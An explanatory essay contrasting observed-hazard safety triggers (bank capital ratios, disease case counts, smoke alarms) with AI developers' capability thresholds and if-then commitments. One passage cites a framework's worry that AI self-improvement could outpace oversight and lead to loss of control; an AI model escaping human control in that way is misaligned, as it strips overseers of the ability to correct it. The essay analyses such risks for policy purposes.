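# Why most safety triggers watch observed hazards while AI capability thresholds rest on anticipated harm

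## What a safety trigger observes and what it assumes

A safety trigger, or trigger regime, is a standing rule that ties a measured condition to a required response. People settle both before the danger arises so that nobody has to argue about them at the time. In an office, for example, an alarm sounds and everyone leaves the building when a detector registers more than a certain density of smoke. Similarly, bank supervisors step in when a bank's capital falls below a fixed share of its assets, and health departments investigate when cases of a disease exceed a certain number.

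Since 2023, AI companies have written their own triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks from its models, contains one for biological and chemical weapons. It applies if a model can give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have strong security for the model and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders.

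A safety trigger's measurements are distinct from the assumptions behind it. A smoke alarm goes off because something is smouldering, while OpenAI's trigger can go off because of test results, before anyone has suffered the harm the rule guards against. These cases suggest that most safety triggers fire on a hazard that already exists, while AI triggers depend on a model of harm that nobody has yet seen, which is nearly right but blurs that distinction.

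### The parts of a trigger

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Harm is the loss itself, such as deaths, injuries or financial damage. For example, a frayed cable is a hazard. If it starts a fire that burns out a flat, that damage is the harm, and the risk depends on how likely such a fire is and how bad it would be.

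A trigger measures a quantity or property, called the indicator, and requires a response when the indicator reaches a set value, called the threshold. The response might be leaving the building, raising new capital or holding back an AI model.

The remaining part is the harm model, which explains how crossing the threshold leads to harm and how likely that is. The rule often leaves it unstated. A smoke alarm's harm model is so familiar that nobody spells it out: smoke indoors often means fire, fire in an occupied building can kill within minutes, and people who leave early usually live. Without that account, there would be no reason to choose one smoke density over another as the threshold. A detector set to a tenth of the usual density would cause evacuations over burnt toast. The actual setting reflects a judgement about how often smoke of a given density comes from a dangerous fire and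 how many false alarms people will tolerate.

People who work on AI call their harm model a threat model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, uses the term for the specific ways that models might pose threats. A full threat model includes who or what would cause the harm, the steps involved, and what the AI adds that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. OpenAI maintains one for each area of capability it tracks and derives its thresholds from them.

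Both kinds of trigger have an indicator and a harm model, and the word "hazard" does not distinguish them. Under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon is a hazard as soon as someone can use it, even if no one ever does. A rule that watches for such a model is therefore watching for a hazard that exists, so it seems no different from a smoke alarm in this respect.

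Safety triggers differ in why people consider something a hazard. Fire investigators know that smoke is a sign of danger because they have seen what follows it many thousands of times. People have no such experience with the AI model, so they infer the hazard from an argument about what a malicious person could do with its help. An observed-hazard trigger uses as its indicator the present state of a hazard that already exists and that people recognise from past harm. An anticipatory trigger is one that people justify with a model of a kind of harm that has not yet occurred.

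### If-then commitments

The AI version of a trigger is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its basic form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. A developer names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need, and promises to hold back such a model's release or further development until those safeguards are ready. The primer's running example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire capability; the more common term is capability threshold. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it,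 so a developer that can meet neither condition should not keep the model.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether the capability is coming can sign the same document. Those who think it is about to arrive can expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

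Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to publish their own frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

The early policies were more alike in what triggered a response than in what the response would be. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in each risk area. It would not deploy a model graded high after safeguards, or further develop one graded critical. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time. Google DeepMind listed thresholds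 and possible mitigations but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, left the choice of mitigation for each threshold to be made case by case. That first version therefore had an indicator and a threshold but no fixed response. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and changed several of its stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

Conditional commitments are also used outside AI. Bengio and colleagues define if-then commitments as agreements, frameworks or regulations that specify actions to take when predefined conditions are met, and bank capital rules and office fire procedures both fit that definition. The AI commitments of 2023 were unusual in their subject matter. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its first policy, describes it as an attempt to deal with risks "not present at the time the policy is written", whereas fire procedures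 usually deal with a hazard that is already known.

### What a capability test measures

A capability is harder to observe than smoke. The Carnegie Endowment primer starts from an ideal experiment. Researchers would recruit determined people with no deep expertise, give them some time and money, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. Some would have the AI model's help, and a control group would not. If the people with the model succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the control group, the model would have the tripwire capability. No one can run this experiment because it involves making and releasing weapons.

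Testers use substitutes for real weapons work. They can set laboratory tasks that resemble its hardest steps but use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of a future AI model over a chat channel, to learn where in the process advice helps most. The easiest method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, and most testing was of this kind when Karnofsky wrote. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the real work, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it.

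By 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

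A developer can partly remedy this with a buffer, requiring the response when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. The developer may take on the burden of responding too early if the capability is further off than it looked. But the buffer allows for the chance that testers have missed what the model could do with better prompting, further training or more tools.

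These are all difficulties with the indicator, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on the threat model. Even a perfect test would show only that a model can coach a novice, leaving open whether any novice will try, whether the attempt would succeed, and how many people would die. Testers infer a capability from the test score, then use the harm model to infer harm from that capability. A smoke alarm also relies on two inferences, from the reading to a fire and from the fire to harm, but people have seen both prove correct.

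### When a response is worth its cost

The usual way to justify a threshold is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability of harm if nobody responds, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *C* the cost of the response. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The harm model enters because *p* depends on the indicator. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of harm when the indicator stands at *x*. The right threshold is then the value of *x* at which *p*(*x*) × *L* equals *C*. The cost and the loss fix a line on the scale of probabilities, but a detector or a test does not measure probabilities. Somebody has to supply the function that turns smoke density, or skill at virology, into a chance of disaster.

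An example with invented numbers shows how much the source of that function matters. Suppose that releasing a powerful AI model could cause a $100 billion loss, and that adequate safeguards would cost $1 billion per release. (The loss is somewhat below the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which also counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people.) The threshold is then $1 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1%. The developer should pay for the safeguards if the chance of disaster per release is above 1%; otherwise the money is better spent elsewhere.

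Now suppose that 20 models have come out without any such disaster. It is tempting to conclude that the chance is small. If each release carries the same probability *p*, the chance of 20 harmless releases in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The record is therefore compatible with any risk from zero up to about 14% per release. The 1% line is well inside that range, so nobody can tell from the record whether a model's risk is above or below it. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would take about 300 harmless releases, since 0.99^n falls to 0.05 when *n* is roughly 299. In general, the bound after *n* trials without an event is about 3/*n*.

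A run of 20 clean releases also does little to distinguish a high risk from a low one. If the true risk were 5%, five times the line, such a run would still happen about 36% of the time. If the risk were 0.1%, a tenth of the line, it would happen 98% of the time. The run therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one, although the two figures differ fifty-fold and would lead to opposite decisions. Someone who already had good reasons to believe the higher figure could reasonably continue to believe it.

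For a hazard with a long history, by contrast, officials might have records of 10,000 similar cases, of which 200 ended in harm. They would then estimate the rate at 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%, which lies entirely above the line. They could set the threshold even if they understood very little about why the harm happens.

Waiting to learn the risk from a record of disasters is also expensive. If the true risk were 2% per release, 300 releases without safeguards would cause six disasters on average and cost $600 billion, while safeguards on all 300 would have cost $300 billion.

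The calculation assumes that releases are independent and carry the same risk, which is a poor assumption for AI. Different models face the same attackers and often use the same safeguarding methods, so a single newly found weakness could expose several at once, and 20 releases therefore count as fewer than 20 independent trials. More important, models become more capable. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were incapable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, optimists and pessimists would both have predicted no disasters up to that date, and the absence of disasters is almost no evidence about the first model capable of causing one. The effective number of trials for such a model may be close to zero, in which case the 14% upper bound is too low.

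The rule also simplifies by assuming that the response removes all of the risk. If a response removes only half of the risk, it is worthwhile when half of *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, which raises the threshold in the example from 1% to 2%. The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a small but certain loss of the same expected size. Many people would want to act well below the threshold if a society could not recover from the harm. These refinements change the threshold, but applying it still requires an estimate of *p*.

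Without a record, the estimate has to come from a chain of reasoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some capable group will attempt an attack with a given model, a 50% chance that the model's help makes the difference between failure and success, and a 20% chance that a successful attack reaches the $100 billion scale. Multiplied together, these give 1%, which is exactly on the line, so doubling or halving any one of them would determine whether the developer should act. Few people would defend any of the three numbers to within a factor of two. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds of aviation and nuclear power, and this uncertainty is probably one reason why. The frameworks use capability thresholds instead, with words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" in place of *p*.

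### Observed or forecast, from a record or from theory

Safety triggers differ in two separate ways. An authority may observe the indicator now or forecast it, and the harm model behind the threshold may come from a record of past cases or from theory. These distinctions form a two-by-two grid.

| | Harm model from a record | Harm model from theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator observed now** | Smoke density in a building; a bank's capital; counts of disease cases | A capability test on a finished AI model |
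| **Indicator forecast** | An evacuation order based on a hurricane's predicted path | Safeguards that fall due when a developer expects AI to double the pace of AI progress |

A safety trigger can depend on a forecast and still be based on a hazard people have observed before. When officials order an evacuation for a hurricane, the storm may still be two days from land, and the forecast could be wrong. But hurricanes have struck coasts many times, so officials know from experience what a storm of a given strength does to low-lying houses, even though they are uncertain where this one will go.

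An AI capability test records what an existing model can do, so it is more like a smoke reading than a weather forecast. The harm is still in the future. Critics who call capability thresholds speculation and defenders who call them measurement can both be right, because the critics are describing the anticipated harm and the defenders are describing the observed capability.

The bottom right-hand cell is the most speculative, and some AI triggers fall in it. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for models that automate research is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, with AI's own contribution plausibly a substantial cause. The threshold belongs in the upper cell if the company observes the doubling, and in the lower one if it only expects it. Either way, the harm model is theoretical, because it assumes that very fast progress could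 bring on other dangers before anyone is ready for them.

Record and theory can't always be separated cleanly, because a harm model is a series of steps, and some may have a historical record while others don't. Terrorists have used chemical weapons, and epidemics have killed millions, but there is no record of the middle step, in which an AI model supplies the missing expertise. OpenAI's two capability levels roughly follow this division. A High capability would significantly increase the risk along existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one would open a new route "with no ready precedent". Reactor limits also combine observation and theory, since operators read pressure and temperature directly, but engineers derived many of the limits from accidents they had only imagined.

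A workable test is whether someone could estimate *p*, the probability of harm once the indicator is past the threshold, by counting past cases. They could for smoke and hurricanes. For a novice with an AI adviser, they could count how often untrained people have attempted such attacks and how often they failed, but they would still have to guess how much the adviser changes the odds. This test also avoids the dispute over whether AI-assisted terrorism is a new kind of harm or an old kind with a new tool, because it depends only on whether past cases are enough to estimate *p*.

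By that test, OpenAI's thresholds are anticipatory almost by definition. One of the company's requirements for tracking a category is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost, or with the same sort of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021 without advanced AI. A danger whose whole path to harm already had a long record before advanced AI would fail that criterion, and OpenAI would have to deal with it under another policy. OpenAI says in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that net-new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

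AI safety triggers don't have to rest on anticipated harm. A legislature could make safeguards compulsory once investigators have proved that an AI model was essential to a biological attack. This observed-hazard trigger would be much easier to defend against the charge of speculation, but the first proven case might be the catastrophe that the rule was supposed to prevent. Records of observed hazards can also begin to form where there were none. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company slowed its training in August 2026. One was a security incident that had already happened, involving the AI company Hugging Face, and the other was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might pass a capability threshold.

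### Leading indicators, forecasts and precaution

Leading indicators are easy to confuse with anticipatory triggers. A leading indicator changes before the underlying problem has fully developed, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Both terms describe when a measurement changes, not whether the harm has happened before. A rise in doctor visits for fever, for example, can be a leading indicator of an influenza epidemic, even though influenza is a well-documented harm.

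The two ideas are independent even within a single AI threshold. OpenAI defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement by either of two signs. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a speed-up, sustained over several months, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The speed-up lags behind the capability that produces it, but it may still come before the harm that worries OpenAI, which is that new capabilities and risks would arrive faster than its oversight could cope with, and that people could lose control of the system. Both signs therefore belong to an anticipatory trigger.

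A forecast alone doesn't require anyone to act. It becomes part of a trigger when a rule attaches a response to it, as with the hurricane. Companies also use forecasts for planning. A developer that expects to reach a capability threshold in two years can work out how many security engineers to hire by then, and the Carnegie Endowment primer lists this as a benefit of if-then commitments. The developer makes that hiring plan because the trigger exists, but the forecast behind the plan is not the threshold.

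Precaution, the broadest of the three, is the view that people may act against a serious danger before they have firm proof of it. That view could support a ban on a whole technology, a standing safety margin or a moratorium with no end date. An anticipatory trigger is a narrow and fairly permissive application, since it leaves every model below the threshold alone. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. A capability threshold addresses the dilemma by requiring evidence that the capability is present, or at least close, rather than proof that harm has occurred.

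The phrase "at least close" adds a second kind of precaution. When tests are inconclusive, a developer must decide whether the burden is to prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, and developers have recently chosen to require proof of safety. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) justifies stricter controls on the ground that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic likewise applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. These choices respond to doubt about the indicator, and they would make sense even for a harm with a long record, just as people leave a building when the alarm sounds without first looking for the fire.

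## Bank capital ratios and disease case counts

Bank supervision and outbreak control fit the idea of an observed-hazard trigger better than most safety regimes do. Officials in both fields watch a measure with a long record, capital ratios for banks and case counts for disease, but these measures tend to lag behind the hazard. Banks often get into serious trouble a year or more before their capital runs low, and an epidemic keeps growing while doctors and laboratories report the first cases.

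### Capital and the 1991 law

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts. A bank that has $100 million in loans and securities and owes depositors $92 million has $8 million in capital. If it loses $5 million on bad loans, the owners bear the loss, capital falls to $3 million, and the depositors can still get all their money back. If it loses $10 million, it owes $2 million more than it owns. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, then covers depositors up to $250,000 each from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay into.

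Supervisors express capital as a ratio so they can compare banks of different sizes. The leverage ratio is a bank's best-quality capital, called tier 1, divided by its average total assets. The risk-based ratios instead divide by a total in which safer assets count for less, so a bank needs less capital to hold government bonds than to hold the same amount of business loans.

Congress built a trigger on these ratios in 1991, after a wave of bank failures in the 1980s had depleted the insurance funds. Critics had accused regulators of forbearance, or leaving a troubled bank alone in the hope that it will recover. This is dangerous because the managers of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose and may take large risks with depositors' money. The new law, known as prompt corrective action, made some responses compulsory. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*,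 is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund".

The law sorts banks into five categories. The current ratios for national banks come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital categories*:

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
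| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet every ratio in that category's row to belong to one of the top two categories. A bank with 9% total capital and 6% tier 1 capital is therefore undercapitalized if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, and some small banks may use a simpler test.

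The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, lists the restrictions for each capital category. Banks in the top two categories face few, though any bank that is less than well capitalized faces limits on brokered deposits and the interest rates it pays on deposits. An undercapitalized bank must stop paying dividends and management fees, and it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It also faces limits on growth and needs approval to buy another company, open branches or enter a new line of business.

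A significantly undercapitalized bank needs permission to give its senior executives bonuses or raise their pay above its recent average. The regulator must also impose at least one other measure, such as making the bank replace its managers, sell new shares or shrink. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, it can't make unusual transactions without approval, and regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

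Regulators still use the process. *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'* (Campbell, 2026) describes a July 2026 case against Small Business Bank. It was the third enforcement action against the bank since 2023, so regulators had already found serious problems there.

### How far capital lags

Capital falls late because a loss doesn't reduce a bank's capital until the bank records it. When a borrower starts missing payments, the bank is supposed to set money aside for the likely loss, but banks tend to put this off until an examiner insists. A bank can therefore report healthy capital ratios while its loans are going bad.

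*The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (Peek and Rosengren, 1996) measures the delay using all federally insured banks in New England from 1988 to 1994. During that period, a banking crisis caused 77 of the region's commercial and savings banks to fail. For each bank, the paper compares the quarter in which its leverage ratio fell below 4%, the line for an undercapitalized bank, with the quarter in which examiners downgraded its CAMEL rating. Examiners read a bank's loan files and rate it from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, which is its ability to pay out cash on demand. The CAMEL rating combines these grades.

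Examiners usually identified troubled banks before their leverage ratios fell below 4%. They downgraded 182 banks to a 4, which means that failure is possible, and only 15 of those had a ratio below 4% at the time, while 31 had ratios of at least 8%. Of the 136 banks whose ratio did fall below 4%, 103 had a rating of 4 or 5 by then. But ten still had a rating of 1 or 2, and all ten had last been examined more than a year earlier.

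Peek and Rosengren then asked how much warning different triggers would have given of the 77 failures:

| Possible trigger | Banks that crossed it | Of these, banks that failed | Failures with more than a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners' rating of 4 or worse | 224 | 75 | 58 |
| Leverage ratio below 5% | 183 | 77 | 55 |
| Leverage ratio below 4% (the law's line) | 136 | 75 | 40 |

These counts directly give *p*, here the probability of failure. It is 55% (75 of 136) for a New England bank whose capital ratio fell below 4%, 42% for one whose ratio fell below 5%, and 33% for a bank with an examiner's rating of 4.

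The same figures suggest that the law's line triggers action too late. If the aim is to minimize expected losses, a 55% probability of failure would justify a response costing up to about half as much as a failure, and many of the early measures, such as suspending dividends, surely cost less. Raising the line to 5% would have brought in 47 more banks and given more than a year's warning of 15 more failures. However, the sample comes from a severe regional crisis, so the probabilities would be lower in ordinary times. Some banks that crossed a line may also have survived because examiners stepped in, in which case they were not false alarms. Peek and Rosengren had no estimate of what false alarms cost, but they proposed using either the 5% line or the examiners' rating.

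In a companion paper, *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?*, Peek and Rosengren (1996) concluded that the 1991 law would have had little or no effect on the New England crisis, because supervisors had already acted at least as early and as severely as the law required.

### The test after 2007

The law had its first national test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. At Congress's request, its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and 30 recovered. The other 46 disappeared with little or no loss to the insurance fund, many through mergers. The 47% failure rate is close to the 55% from New England two decades earlier,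 which is some evidence that the rate is similar from one crisis to the next.

All 270 failures caused a loss to the fund. This is partly a selection effect, since a bank that still has something of value can often find a buyer and avoid failing. A fairer test compares these banks with the 25 that failed without first going through the process. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for banks that had gone through it and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before failure, the process seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

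Regulators told GAO that the process had other benefits. Banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and the 90-day deadline gives the FDIC time to line up buyers, who then bid more. The first benefit would not appear in statistics on failed banks, because the banks it helped did not fail. Still, nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized, which left them little time to raise capital or change strategy.

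The warnings had come much earlier. Regulators keep watch lists of banks that need closer attention, and more than 80% of the failed banks had been on one, for an average of more than a year before they failed. GAO also tested whether other financial figures would have predicted the failures. The clearest predictor was the share of nonperforming loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. At the start of 2007, these made up 1.29% of assets at banks that would later fail, against 0.64% at comparable healthy banks. A year later, when most of the failures were still at least a year away, the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. A one-standard-deviation rise in nonperforming loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%.

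GAO's model, which combined several indicators, worked better still. In early 2008, it gave a failure probability of about 20% to the banks that later failed without ever triggering the capital rule, and about 3% to healthy banks.

Regulators did not always act on what they knew. GAO reviewed 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 and found that half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. Later in the crisis that share fell to about 22%, so supervisors could act sooner once they had seen enough failures.

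### Two well-capitalized banks

In March 2023 two large banks failed within three days of each other, though neither had come close to breaching the capital triggers. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets, and Signature Bank in New York had about $110 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the common equity ratio of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of similar size. Signature's was 10%. A bank needs 6.5% to count as well capitalized. That month the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion.

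Silicon Valley Bank had invested its deposits in long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. That is reasonable if depositors stay, but many of the bank's customers had far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered, so they had a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Banks report their capital once a quarter, so a run can cause a bank to fail before its reported ratio changes.

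Supervisors knew about the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve had raised concerns about Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity and risk management since 2018. In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. The Fed started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. At Signature, the FDIC made recommendations about liquidity in 2018 that were still open in 2023, and it issued its enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

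GAO recommended that Congress consider noncapital triggers, which would require forceful action over problems such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management before those problems reduced capital. Congress had taken no action as of February 2026, according to GAO's tracking. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve told GAO that it was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns.

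Regulators already had some of these powers. The same 1991 law required them to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings so that they would act before capital fell. Congress loosened that requirement in 1994 and largely let regulators decide when to use this authority. Between January 2018 and early 2024, the FDIC used it to escalate a concern only three times, and the Federal Reserve did not do so at all. A 2010 law required the Fed to write early-intervention rules for large bank holding companies that used forward-looking measures. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it.

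Nonperforming loans are as observable as capital, and regulators have a record linking them to bank failure, so ignorance does not explain why the bank trigger comes late. No rule required regulators to act on these loans. A trigger that used them would still respond to an observed hazard, only earlier.

### The case against an earlier trigger

Opponents of earlier triggers reasonably argue that false alarms do harm. A healthy bank may cut its lending or sell assets to avoid a trigger, and false alarms take up examiners' limited time. In New England, two-thirds of the banks that examiners rated 4 or worse did not fail. GAO acknowledged the trade-off but pointed out that missed failures also do harm, and that the right balance depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

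FDIC officials also argued that the factors behind one crisis may be irrelevant to the next, and the events of 2023 support them. GAO's indicators in 2011 included the ratio of securities to liabilities. A high ratio counted as a sign of safety because a bank can sell securities quickly to raise cash. Silicon Valley Bank held many securities, and they were a large part of its problem. Its loans weren't going bad as loans had in 2008, so a trigger based on nonperforming loans would probably have missed it too.

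Examiners' findings are less tied to the last crisis, since an examiner can write up whatever is wrong. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious concern remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Had the guidance existed earlier, they would have had to consider enforcement against Signature as early as 2019. This trigger measures how long a known problem has gone unsolved, so nobody has to guess in advance what the problem will be. Its weakness is that examiners' ratings are confidential and partly a matter of judgement. Anyone can check a leverage ratio, which Peek and Rosengren saw as an advantage of simply raising the capital threshold.

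The Federal Reserve objected that fixed criteria would restrict examiners' discretion when they face new risks. GAO responded by citing a report from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, that recommended rules as a minimum standard, with discretion on top of them. A rule requiring supervisors to act at a set threshold still allows them to act sooner. It could discourage them from doing so if they came to treat the threshold as the point where trouble begins, but nobody has shown that the capital rule had this effect. In New England, supervisors acted well before the threshold that Congress later chose.

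Recent policy has gone the other way. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued a joint rule on when examiners may formally criticize a bank. The rule defines an unsafe practice as an imprudent one that is likely to materially harm the bank's finances or already has, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC (2026) said examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026).

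The word "likely" allows early action. But some of the first warnings about Silicon Valley Bank concerned the design of its internal tests and its contingency plans, and a bank could now argue that such faults are only procedural. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap the higher bar because it could hinder oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

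### How case counts trigger a response

Health departments also compare a current number with a threshold, but they count sick people, so some harm has always happened by the time the count rises. The trigger is meant to prevent the much larger harm that usually follows.

Some disease thresholds are fixed case rates. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends two for districts of 30,000 to 100,000 people in the "meningitis belt" of sub-Saharan Africa, where epidemics of bacterial meningitis return every few years. Three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week is an alert, and health workers investigate, send samples to a laboratory and prepare for an epidemic. Ten per 100,000 in a week, or six cases in a district of 60,000, is an epidemic, and the district should begin mass vaccination if a suitable vaccine exists.

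The two steps reduce the problem of false alarms. An investigation costs much less than a vaccination campaign, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of disaster. In 2014 WHO lowered the thresholds from 5 and 15 because campaigns were starting too late to prevent many cases. The longer record led officials to act earlier, which bank regulators have found much harder to do.

Other thresholds depend on what is normal for the time of year. Suppose a city usually sees 40 cases of an illness in a given winter week, with a standard deviation of 8. Officials might set the threshold two standard deviations above the average, at 56 cases. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a week with no epidemic will exceed that threshold about 2.3% of the time, or roughly once a year. A city that tracks 50 diseases this way would have about one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to three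 standard deviations above the average, or 64 cases, would nearly eliminate the false alarms but delay the response to real epidemics.

For a few diseases, the threshold is a single case. One case of smallpox, which vaccination eradicated by 1980, would be an emergency anywhere. Even with a threshold this low, the estimate of harm still comes from centuries of experience with the disease.

### What countries must report

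The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all the world's countries, set out when a government must tell WHO about an outbreak. By the end, the older version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not require governments to report SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003. In 2005, governments adopted a new version that also covers previously unknown diseases.

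The core of it is a flow chart in Annex 2, the "decision instrument". Four diseases always require notification, even for one case: smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else that might matter internationally, including illness of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
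3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, Ebola and yellow fever. A cholera outbreak in a district that has one every rainy season might get only one yes, for serious impact, and not require notification. The same outbreak in a resort full of foreign tourists would get at least two.

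Annex 2 is therefore less purely a matter of observation than a case count. The first two questions concern what has happened, while the last two ask for a forecast. And if the disease is new, officials have no record of how it behaves, so they must reason from other diseases that spread in similar ways. Countries accept a trigger this loose partly because the required response is only a report. (Some health agencies look further ahead and score influenza viruses that circulate in animals.)

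Notification doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, as with the banks on the watch lists, the right people had the information months before they responded. Guinea reported its outbreak in March, but WHO's Director-General, who decides after hearing a committee of experts, didn't declare an international emergency until August 8. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths.

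Amendments that took effect in September 2025 kept the two-out-of-four test and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must already be an international emergency and require rapid, coordinated international action. It must also be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The Director-General can therefore act on a forecast. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

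### What a ten-day delay costs

Even a low threshold works badly if the count is old. An infected person may feel well for several days, wait a few more before seeing a doctor, and then wait for a laboratory result that has to reach the health department. If the number of cases doubles every *T* days and reports are *d* days behind, then

actual cases = reported cases × 2^(*d*/*T*).

If cases double every 3 days and reports lag by 10 days, the actual number of cases is 2^(10/3), or about 10, times the reported number. When officials see 100 cases, there are about 1,000. If they need another 10 days to organize a response, there will be about 10,000 by the time it starts. This assumes that doctors eventually report every case. If they report only one in four, the actual totals are four times as large.

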